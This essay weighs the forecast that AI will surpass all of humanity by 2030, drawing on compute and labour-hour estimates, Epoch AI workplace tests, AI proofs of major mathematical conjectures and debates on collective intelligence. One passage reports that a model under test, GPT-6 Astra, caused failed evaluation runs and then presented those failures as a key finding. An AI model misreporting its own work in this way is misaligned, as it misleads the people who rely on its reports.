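This total is for a cheap model, assuming the one in the benchmark costs about as much to run as DeepSeek's. By Li and Bye's figures, the best models need 11 to 57 times as much hardware per agent, which reduces the total to roughly 50 to 250 million workers. Splitting the chips by age is crude, since some older chips are better than an H200 and many newer ones are worse than a GB300.

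Not all these chips run agents. Companies use many of them to train new models or to choose the advertisements and videos that people see. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. With a fifth of the chips, the best models would supply as many working hours as perhaps 10 to 50 million people. *OpenAI和Anthropic拥有的AI劳动力，将超过全人类*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports a similar estimate by Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI has an AI workforce of ten million this year. Patel expects these workforces to grow tenfold a year, so that a single company's would exceed the world's population by the end of the decade.

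Tenfold growth is a bold assumption, but the capacity to run agents grows faster than raw computing. Li measured growth of 4.6 times in a year for agent capacity and 2.6 times for raw computing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also note that improvements in running models can be much larger than one would expect from raw speed. If growth of 4.6 times a year continued and every chip ran the best models, AI would begin to supply as many hours of work as eight billion full-time workers sometime between early 2029 and the spring of 2030. Musk's forecast would then be slightly late, if measured in hours.

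But the measure counts an hour as an hour. Li and Bye say plainly that they compare working hours alone, and that agents can work much faster than people while the quality of the work varies. The count also assumes that somebody has useful work for all these agents and can divide it among them. Kim and colleagues' finding that teams of agents did worse than a single agent on step-by-step planning suggests that a billion agents may be worth far less than a billion times one agent. (Holden Karnofsky's argument about the danger from large numbers of AI copies starts from a similar count.)

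### Performance

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo classifies AIs only by their results. An AI is a *t-AGI* if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of intellectual work when the experts get time t for each task. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects and judge whether sentences are grammatical, and a one-hour AGI has to sit exams and diagnose patients. A one-day AGI has to develop apps and review scientific papers, and a one-month AGI has to found startups and make new scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can nearly always break longer projects into parts.

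A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t, and Ngo's bar for superintelligence is a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. This is the most natural reading of Musk's words, and it makes his forecast a strong claim because the system would have to win on most tasks, not just its best ones.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own employees' work give some indication of where the systems of December 2026 stand on this scale. Epoch marks each result against a list of what it would require of a person. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models did eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. This does not mean they could do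 65 percent of the job, because Epoch would have rejected every one of those results, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it.

Some of the failures came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was evaluating too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart even after being given many examples of Epoch's graphic style. However, Hong and colleagues had to drop the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time and Epoch has partly automated it.

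A month later Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. Two Claude models matched the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

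Epoch is a single small organisation, and its test concerns the jobs of the same people who wrote the standard. Paid freelance work gives a broader sample. The Remote Labor Index consists of real online projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which an AI has to complete from start to finish. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, when Fable 5 was the best model tested. Progress is very fast, and the models have improved since July. But a t-AGI has to win most of the time, and in July the best AI still failed about five projects out of six.

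The AI systems of 2026 beat experts at many tasks that take an hour and at some that take far longer, but on these samples of ordinary professional work they do not reliably match one competent person who has a day or so. No single pair of t and n therefore describes them. Commenters on Ngo's post anticipated this. One argued that what a person does with a month matters more than its length. Summarising a ten-thousand-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor both take about a month, but the designer spends it building up ideas that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo conceded that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, though he expected the gaps to be smaller than his critic did. The 2026 results support the critic on design and research judgement, but they support Ngo on mathematics, where AI has proved able to produce new ideas over a long stretch.

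### Why the answers differ

| What is compared | AI systems of December 2026 | Share of eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second | 9 million brains | 0.1% |
| Computing power, brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second | 90 million brains | 1% |
| Hours of work, best models on every chip | 50 to 250 million full-time workers | 0.6 to 3% |
| Hours of work, cheap model on every chip | 2.9 billion full-time workers | 36% |
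| Performance on most professional tasks | less than one expert with a day | none |

A single GB300 shows where the differences come from. By Kurzweil's estimate, it has about half the raw computing power of a brain, so it counts as half a person on that measure. Running a cheap model around the clock, it supplies the hours of about 240 full-time workers, but Epoch AI would not hire any of them. The computing-power measure includes work that the chip might do with ideal software, and the hours measure includes work whether or not anyone can use it. Near misses don't count in Ngo's test, however many the machine can produce.

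Ngo leans towards treating performance as the only measure that matters. He expects the main obstacle to be getting an AI to do a task at all, after which it would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. That seems right when the AI is compared with one expert or one laboratory, but it fails against eight billion people whenever a task splits into independent parts. If everyone worked 2,000 hours in the year, humanity would put in 16 trillion hours, while the best models, running on every AI chip in the world, would put in between 0.1 and 0.5 trillion. At equal speed and quality, humanity would do at least thirty times as much work on any such task. Agents that work thirty times as fast as people would cancel this advantage. An AI needs numbers, speed and quality together to beat everyone.

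Even Ngo's test covers only part of what humanity can do in a year, because he restricts it to cognitive tasks. Humanity also has laboratories, telescopes and hospitals. An AI could design a better drug than any chemist, but faster thinking would not shorten a trial that follows patients for five years. Musk would presumably answer that robots could do the experimental work. He told Fink that robots will eventually outnumber people, and that Tesla would probably begin selling humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027. If "smarter" is supposed to include experimental work, his forecast for 2030 leaves little time for robots to take over the world's laboratories and hospitals.

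### Other forecasters

Musk's dates are much earlier than those of people who forecast more systematically. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

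The panel's dates are at least sixteen years later than Musk's, even though its bar looks lower, since its AI has to beat very good individuals and his has to beat everybody together. The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because the panel's condition covers *every* such occupation, and a single one that AI had not mastered would delay the date. An AI could outdo humanity at science and engineering while remaining a mediocre psychotherapist. The panel also answered in April and May, before the strongest models and most of the striking results of 2026. Some of its members might give earlier dates now, but only a very large revision would bring those dates near 2030.

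Epoch's results fit the panel's view better than Musk's, at least for the present. They are less useful for predicting 2030, because a success rate on freelance projects that rises more than sixfold in nine months can soon exceed 50%. They do show that AI models cannot yet replace a single employee. Musk allows about four years for AI to reach that level and then advance to the level of all humanity.

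### How to check the forecast in 2031

Musk's forecast can't be settled as he worded it. He would have to say whether "AI" means one system or all of them together, which tasks count, and whether humanity may use AI itself. The last point matters most, because people using AI can hardly do worse than AI alone. Genewein and colleagues' idea of human obsolescence suggests a test that avoids this difficulty, which is to compare an AI working alone with the same AI working with a large group of experts on the same problems. If the experts don't improve the results, people no longer add anything in those fields, which seems to be a good part of what Musk means.

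An AI can't be tested against eight billion people, but it could compete with one expert for a day, then ten for a month, then a thousand for a year. A thousand well-paid experts would cost a few hundred million dollars, which an industry that spends close to a trillion a year can afford. If the AI's lead shrank steadily as the group grew from ten people to a thousand, that would suggest a larger group could overtake it. If the lead stayed the same or grew, the claim about all of humanity would become believable, though it would still be an extrapolation over a factor of eight million.

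Testing AI on old unsolved problems is an easier way to compare it with much larger groups of people, because research fields have already tried and failed to solve them. The choice of problems can bias the comparison, however. Newspapers report the problems that AI solves but rarely the ones it tries and fails to solve, so a fair test would need a list fixed in advance, drawn from many fields and including questions that only an experiment can answer.

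## The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the closest thing to a direct contest between AI and a whole human profession, because its famous problems stay the same for decades, everyone agrees on what would count as an answer, and generations of mathematicians have failed to solve them. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to solve many such problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes 372 results that OpenAI released on a single day in October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her. AI systems solved even more famous problems in the following weeks.

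### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by one and themselves, become rarer as numbers grow, but in no regular pattern. A standard formula estimates how many there are up to any point. Up to a trillion, it gives about 37.6 billion, which is only 38,000 too high. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann linked the errors of this estimate to what is now called the zeta function. The function's inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Riemann hypothesized that wherever the function equals zero, apart from some trivial cases, the real part of the input is exactly 1/2. If he was right, the error up to a number x stays below roughly the square root of x, which for a trillion is a million. This is the best possible bound on the error, as Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

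Mathematicians tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years. A proof carries a $1 million prize, according to *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). In August 2026, Anthropic described an attempt in which Claude did not prove the hypothesis but found a new result on a related question. Neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found together.

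The proof grew out of Sergei Stepanov's argument about an easier version of the hypothesis, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov built an expression that vanishes many times over at every point he wanted to count. This limits the number of points, because an expression of limited size can vanish only so many times in total. But checking for repeated vanishing involves differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had found a simple setting in which two new ideas worked together, and he steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. Claude then proposed replacing repeated vanishing with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge said that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he had not yet mastered large parts of the mathematics when he released the proof.

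Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof is explicit enough for a computer to check, and did not publish a readable paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. The formal statement was written before the proof, in a project that Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude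 could have adjusted it to suit their argument.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks on his university's computers. His page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also covers a shorter version that Claude, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic posted five days after the original. The shorter version proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth of the original length. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers. The 265-page draft still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

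### VP ≠ VNP

The *permanent* of a square table of numbers with n rows and n columns is a sum of products. Each product multiplies n entries, no two of which share a row or a column, and the sum includes every possible choice of such entries. The *determinant* is the same sum, except that half of the products are subtracted. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

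The number of products grows very quickly with the size of the table, but mathematicians have long known a shortcut for computing the determinant. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no combination of additions and multiplications gives such a shortcut for the permanent. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that have a shortcut, and VNP is a class that includes the permanent, so the conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP. It is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

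Anthropic published a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI published another later the same day. Aaronson compares them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations needed for the permanent grows at least as fast as

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c, while OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power of n, such as n³, can be written as 2^(3 · log n), so the bound eventually overtakes all of them, as the conjecture requires. It may do so very slowly. If c were 1, with logarithms to base 2, it would overtake n³ only for tables with more than 134 million rows. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the true cost could be far higher than the bound.

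The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic's proof adapts a method of Volker Strassen's to split the problem into two cases. It settles one by measuring how many rows of a table are independent, and the other by diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book". Neither laboratory used geometric complexity theory, the elaborate programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni designed for this kind of question.

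People contributed much less to the VP ≠ VNP proof than to the Riemann proof. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. No human mathematician had checked the argument when the company released it, so people at first had to rely on the Lean check.

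### Invariant subspaces and spanning trees

When a globe turns, almost every point on it moves, but the axis and the plane of the equator each stay in place as a whole. Mathematicians call such a line or plane an *invariant subspace*. The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. It asks whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a transformation that keeps straight lines straight and stretches nothing beyond a fixed factor) must leave some closed subspace in place, other than the origin and the whole space.

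Mathematicians had worked on the invariant subspace problem since the middle of the twentieth century, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) gives some of the history. In the 1980s Per Enflo and C. J. Read found operators with no invariant subspace, but only in more general spaces, where angles need not be defined. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville separately posted papers claiming that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a Hilbert space operator that has none, so both papers are wrong.

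An internal Claude model found this operator, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The paper has five pages, which Antipov (2026) contrasts with a century of research in the headline *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. *Go Check Yourself* rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three separate proof checkers. It also removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the theorem false, and the proof failed as it should. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

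The last of these results is an algorithm. Suppose a company wants to connect a number of towns by cable as cheaply as possible and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects them all is a *minimum spanning tree*. Computers find such trees easily, but it was not known whether they could always do so in a number of steps proportional to the number of links, without making random choices. The best earlier method missed this by a factor that stays below five for any network that could exist, so the gap mattered only in theory, but researchers had been unable to close it for decades. Moshkovitz spent about two years on the problem.

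On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that closes the gap. In the passage Aaronson quotes, they credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three verified the result, then simplified and clarified it.

### What follows from the profession's failure

Thousands of able people failed to solve these problems over decades, and AI systems solved them. One might infer that AI is better than all those people together, at least on these problems. Because mathematicians publish their results and build on one another's work, comparing AI with them is a better test of collective ability than a contest with one expert.

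But the inference is weak if it rests on a single problem. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved from about 1637 until Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and nobody concluded that Wiles was more intelligent than the rest of humanity. Anyone who solves an old problem has succeeded where everyone else failed, often with tools that earlier people did not have.

The AI results are more impressive because they are so numerous and came so fast. Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years. Claude proved VP ≠ VNP, settled the invariant subspace problem and found much of the Riemann proof, and Anthropic released all three results in less than two weeks. The results span complexity theory, functional analysis and number theory, and hardly anyone is an expert in all three fields. No person or university department has a comparable record. Aaronson now speaks of "newly superhuman AI mathematicians"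 (*Every call*, 2026), which seems right for proving theorems that somebody has already stated.

The human effort that the AI had to beat is harder to measure. A young mathematician who spends ten years on the Riemann hypothesis may end up with nothing to publish, so most sensibly work on something else. The AI outdid the effort the profession made, which may be far less than if every number theorist had worked on the hypothesis together. The results therefore support a claim about humanity as it is organised, but provide little evidence about a perfectly coordinated humanity.

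The Riemann proof was also joint work. Alpöge provided months of expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report cited in *No. 035*, a digest of reactions to the proof (Torres, 2026). An expert could evidently still help a great deal with the Riemann proof, so people were not yet obsolete there in Genewein and colleagues' sense. People seem to have contributed little to the other two proofs after choosing the problem.

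### Debts to the human record

All these systems learned mathematics from people. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP combine techniques that complexity theorists already knew. Some of the systems' results may also owe something to more recent human work. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, Scientific American reported the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations.

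This objection would settle whether AI could have created mathematics from nothing. But the mathematicians who failed had the same books and papers, and they too had learned almost everything they knew from other people, so that shared knowledge can't explain why only the AI found the proofs. Some of the AI work also doesn't look like a rearrangement of old ideas. Moshkovitz complained that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was almost unreadable, but she also described its central construction as completely new and as "some alien craziness".

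A more careful critic might say that AI can finish what people have nearly finished, but cannot yet solve a problem if nobody has published a promising approach to it. P versus NP may be such a problem. Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and he thinks nobody has a good way to begin. He compares using language models on it to "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon".

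One of his readers replied that AI might soon do centuries' worth of research in months. The reader added that proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, required ruling out every possible arrangement and must once have looked just as hopeless. Aaronson does not know whether a proof of P ≠ NP will come next week or in a year. Fortnow's reasons are specific to the problem and deserve some weight, but the Riemann hypothesis went from no progress to a proof in about three months. A proof of P ≠ NP by an AI would largely answer the careful critic.

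### Who chose the questions

People chose the problems as well. Riemann and Valiant stated theirs long before anyone could give them to a machine. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem to him.

It doesn't matter who sets the problems in a problem-solving contest, as long as both sides get the same ones. AI systems can also find results that nobody asked for. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and the company called the theorem Claude found an "unintended byproduct" of that request.

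Still, asking good questions is a large part of mathematics. Valiant's conjecture gave complexity theorists a goal for 47 years, which may have been worth more to them than many proofs. None of the results described here shows an AI posing a question of that importance. This may only be because too little time has passed, since it can take decades to recognize a good question. So far, the evidence shows that AI is better than the profession at proving theorems, but not that it is better at mathematics as a whole.

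### Answers that a machine can check

A computer can check a proof, which gives AI an advantage in mathematics that it lacks in most other work. If only one in a thousand of a model's attempts at a problem is right, and it makes ten thousand attempts, a program that checks them all will almost certainly find a correct proof. Without the program, an expert would have to search ten thousand manuscripts for the about ten that are right, and might need weeks for each. The same checks can be used in training, so that a model can practise without waiting for a human to mark its work.

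The checks are very reliable but not perfect. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became so good at finding bugs in 2026 that they exposed several in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every proof. Breitner therefore built a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and the Riemann proof passed it. A more common problem is that the code proves something other than what the accompanying paper claims. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the right theorem. This is why the Lean community carefully compared Alpöge's theorem with a statement that people had written earlier.

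The AI still deserves credit because a checker can only accept or reject a proof, not suggest where to look. There are so many possible arguments that blind guessing would never reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Human mathematicians could use Lean too, but they seldom did so for long proofs because translating them took years. AI is removing that obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude translated a complete proof of the theorem into Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a community project to do the same, which he expected to take years.

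AI can also be used to assess some arguments without a formal checker. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, one expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

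Machine checking doesn't diminish the mathematical results, but it makes them a poor guide to work in which nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

### The failures that nobody publishes

AI companies have an interest in publicising their successes. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge announced his proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing horrible and denied any cynical motive. Companies sometimes report failures, as Anthropic did in August, but nobody outside them knows how many problems they have given their models.

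Some of the successes also proved smaller than they first appeared. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Terence Tao has tracked AI solutions to them. Novaknown reports that 14 of the 32 solutions were already in the literature. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-written papers within a day because of a sign error.

None of this affects the individual results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be correct however many failed attempts preceded it, and most of mathematicians' own failed attempts over 160 years also went unpublished. But we can't work out from the announcements what share of open problems AI can solve, and we would need to know that to claim that AI is better than the mathematical profession at proving theorems in general.

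In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and did not choose them to suit AI. Over the next 26 years people solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Within three months in 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and, with Alpöge, the Riemann hypothesis. Seven problems are too few to give a reliable success rate, but because the list was fixed in advance, selective reporting can't easily explain two solutions in three months.

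### Beyond mathematics

The argument should apply best to other work whose results are easy to test. Code-breaking is an example, since an attack either recovers the secret or doesn't. At the end of November, Aaronson wrote that he knew of a coming AI breakthrough in the theory of code-breaking, though not one that would immediately endanger any system in use. He added that it would be astonishing luck if all of today's cryptography survived the new AI mathematicians. Much of programming is similar, because a test can show whether a program gives the right output.

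Most other work differs from mathematics in more than being harder to check. A mathematical problem comes with everything one needs to know written down, whereas a doctor or a manager has to find out what the problem is, often from people who describe it badly. Failed attempts also matter much less in mathematics. A mathematician who makes a thousand bad attempts and one good one is a great success, but that record would be unacceptable in a surgeon.

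GPT-6.2 Astra has these abilities to very different degrees. In the same month that Khanna, Putterman and Song credited it with the main ideas of their algorithm, it failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any of the tasks it tried. A system can therefore do better than every expert on a problem they have studied for decades and still be unable to replace one of them at work.

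## The view that intelligence already belongs to societies

Musk's forecast and the contests with mathematicians both set AI on one side and humanity on the other. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in the journal *Science*, reject that arrangement. All three belong to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team, and Evans is also a sociologist at the University of Chicago. They argue that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one", so that it is unclear what exceeding the human scale would even mean. They expect the next leap to come from mixed societies of people and AI, not from a single enormous mind that improves itself. (Good had already allowed that his machine might be several machines linked together.)

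### Earlier leaps

Evans and colleagues argue mainly from history. They write that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let people pass on what they had learned, so each generation could start where the last one stopped, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet". Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they served the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was. Language models continue this development because they learn from the accumulated writing of human societies.

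The later steps support the argument well, because people's abilities have changed enormously since the first cities while their brains have hardly changed. But Evans and colleagues say that none of the earlier leaps was an upgrade to individual brains, and the primate example doesn't fit that claim. According to the hypothesis they cite, life in large groups favoured individuals with bigger brains. Society was the cause, but bigger brains were a large part of the result, and chimpanzees would not have produced writing just by reorganising their groups.

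If Evans and colleagues are right, "smarter than all of humanity" is a badly posed claim. Intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale for ranking machines against people. AI also grows out of human society and works inside it, so the two are hard to separate and compare. The first objection is true, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, we can rank them without deciding how to weigh the events. Ngo's test likewise requires only a count of the tasks at which an AI does better. The lack of a clear boundary is a more serious problem, though we can still ask what a mixed society would lose without its machines or without its people.

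### Debate inside a single model

The newest evidence in the essay comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Evans and Agüera y Arcas. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including the closest relatives of both. They then used another AI model to look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, and clashes between viewpoints.

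Among texts of similar length, R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, a related ordinary model, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. When the models were asked to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judging model counted seven distinct viewpoints in R1's reasoning and only one in V3's. R1 generated new wordings from one viewpoint and, from another, objections to wordings that added ideas the original lacked.

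Conversation might accompany good reasoning without causing it, so the team also tested its effect directly. They had a much smaller model derived from R1 play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. Pushing the pattern the other way reduced accuracy to 23.8 percent.

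In a further experiment, the team trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for right answers in the right format. Even so, its responses came to include more self-questioning and more conflict between viewpoints. The team also found that models first trained on worked solutions written as dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. With one small Llama model, accuracy late in training was 40 percent after dialogues and about 18 percent after monologues.

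Evans and colleagues claim more than this when they write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks. The interventions used small models and mostly an arithmetic puzzle. For the large models and the hard problems, the evidence is a statistical association that depends on another AI's reading of the text. When Kim, Lai and colleagues tested that AI on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, it matched 82 percent of the words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers and 69 percent in debates with four. A model that writes "wait, that can't be right" may also just be checking its work, as anyone can do alone. The team declines to say whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

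If it really is a discussion, then a useful society fits inside one model, and a model that can supply its own critics has less need of other minds, including human ones. This is a problem for Evans and colleagues' conclusion that more powerful AI will come from richer social systems and not from "a single colossal oracle".

### What makes a group of people good

For the human side, Evans and colleagues cite *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010), which found a single factor behind the performance of small groups. Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In one study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources, and then played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to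 do well at the others, as individuals do on intelligence tests. A group's score on the general factor had a correlation of 0.52 with its success at draughts, while the average intelligence of its members had a correlation of only 0.18, which could have been chance.

A second study of 152 groups, which ended with an architectural design task, gave similar results. Across both studies, groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse when a few people did most of the talking.

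Later researchers disputed whether groups have one general ability. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, found little support for it in six samples, and suspected that participants who made little effort had inflated even that. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. However, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that all 22 studies came from the team that had proposed the factor, and that most other published work disagrees with it. Their own test of 29 student groups favoured two factors. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), who defend the factor, have since revised their model in *The Structure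 of Collective Intelligence*. They analysed data from the same number of studies, people and groups, and found that a hierarchy with three components (collective memory, attention and reasoning) fits best.

It is also uncertain how far a group's ability depends on its members' intelligence. Rowe, Hattie and Munro cite studies by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups, the opposite of what Woolley's team had found. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on separate tasks, which explains about 7 percent of the differences in performance.

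Even if Woolley's team is right on every disputed point, the research offers little support for Evans and colleagues' view of civilisation as a whole. The factor describes how groups differ from one another, and it could exist even if every group did worse than its best member working alone. No group in the 2010 studies had more than five members. Machines could also have an advantage whichever side of the dispute is right. If a group's ability comes from its members' ability, a society of sufficiently able machines should outdo a society of people. If it comes from good organisation, engineers can reorganise AI agents far more freely than anyone can reorganise a university.

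### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet made a bolder version of the argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He held that most of our intelligence is in our civilisation's books, tools, languages and institutions, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". He concluded that a better brain would change little, because brains had never held progress back. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped popularise the idea of self-improving AI, answered almost paragraph by paragraph in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

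| Chollet's argument | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|
| All intelligence is specialised. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. | Humans can solve a much broader range of problems than octopuses, which is why humans have walked on the Moon. |
| Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. | Human children reliably had other people around them, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could do without them. Engineers might still build one. |
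| People with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. | All humans have nearly the same kind of brain. The cleverest chimpanzees never built a rocket, and humans did. |
| As systems get smarter parts, they become harder to coordinate. | By that reasoning, humans could not be much smarter than chimpanzees. |
| Science advances at a steady pace although more people and better tools work on it. | That is broadly true of recent decades, probably because institutions work badly. World output has grown exponentially. |

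The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but disagreed with him about the pace of science. Barak thought that science had been accelerating because scientists use each advance to make the next. He added that even a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. Such a population would count as a society in Chollet's sense even though none of its members would be human.

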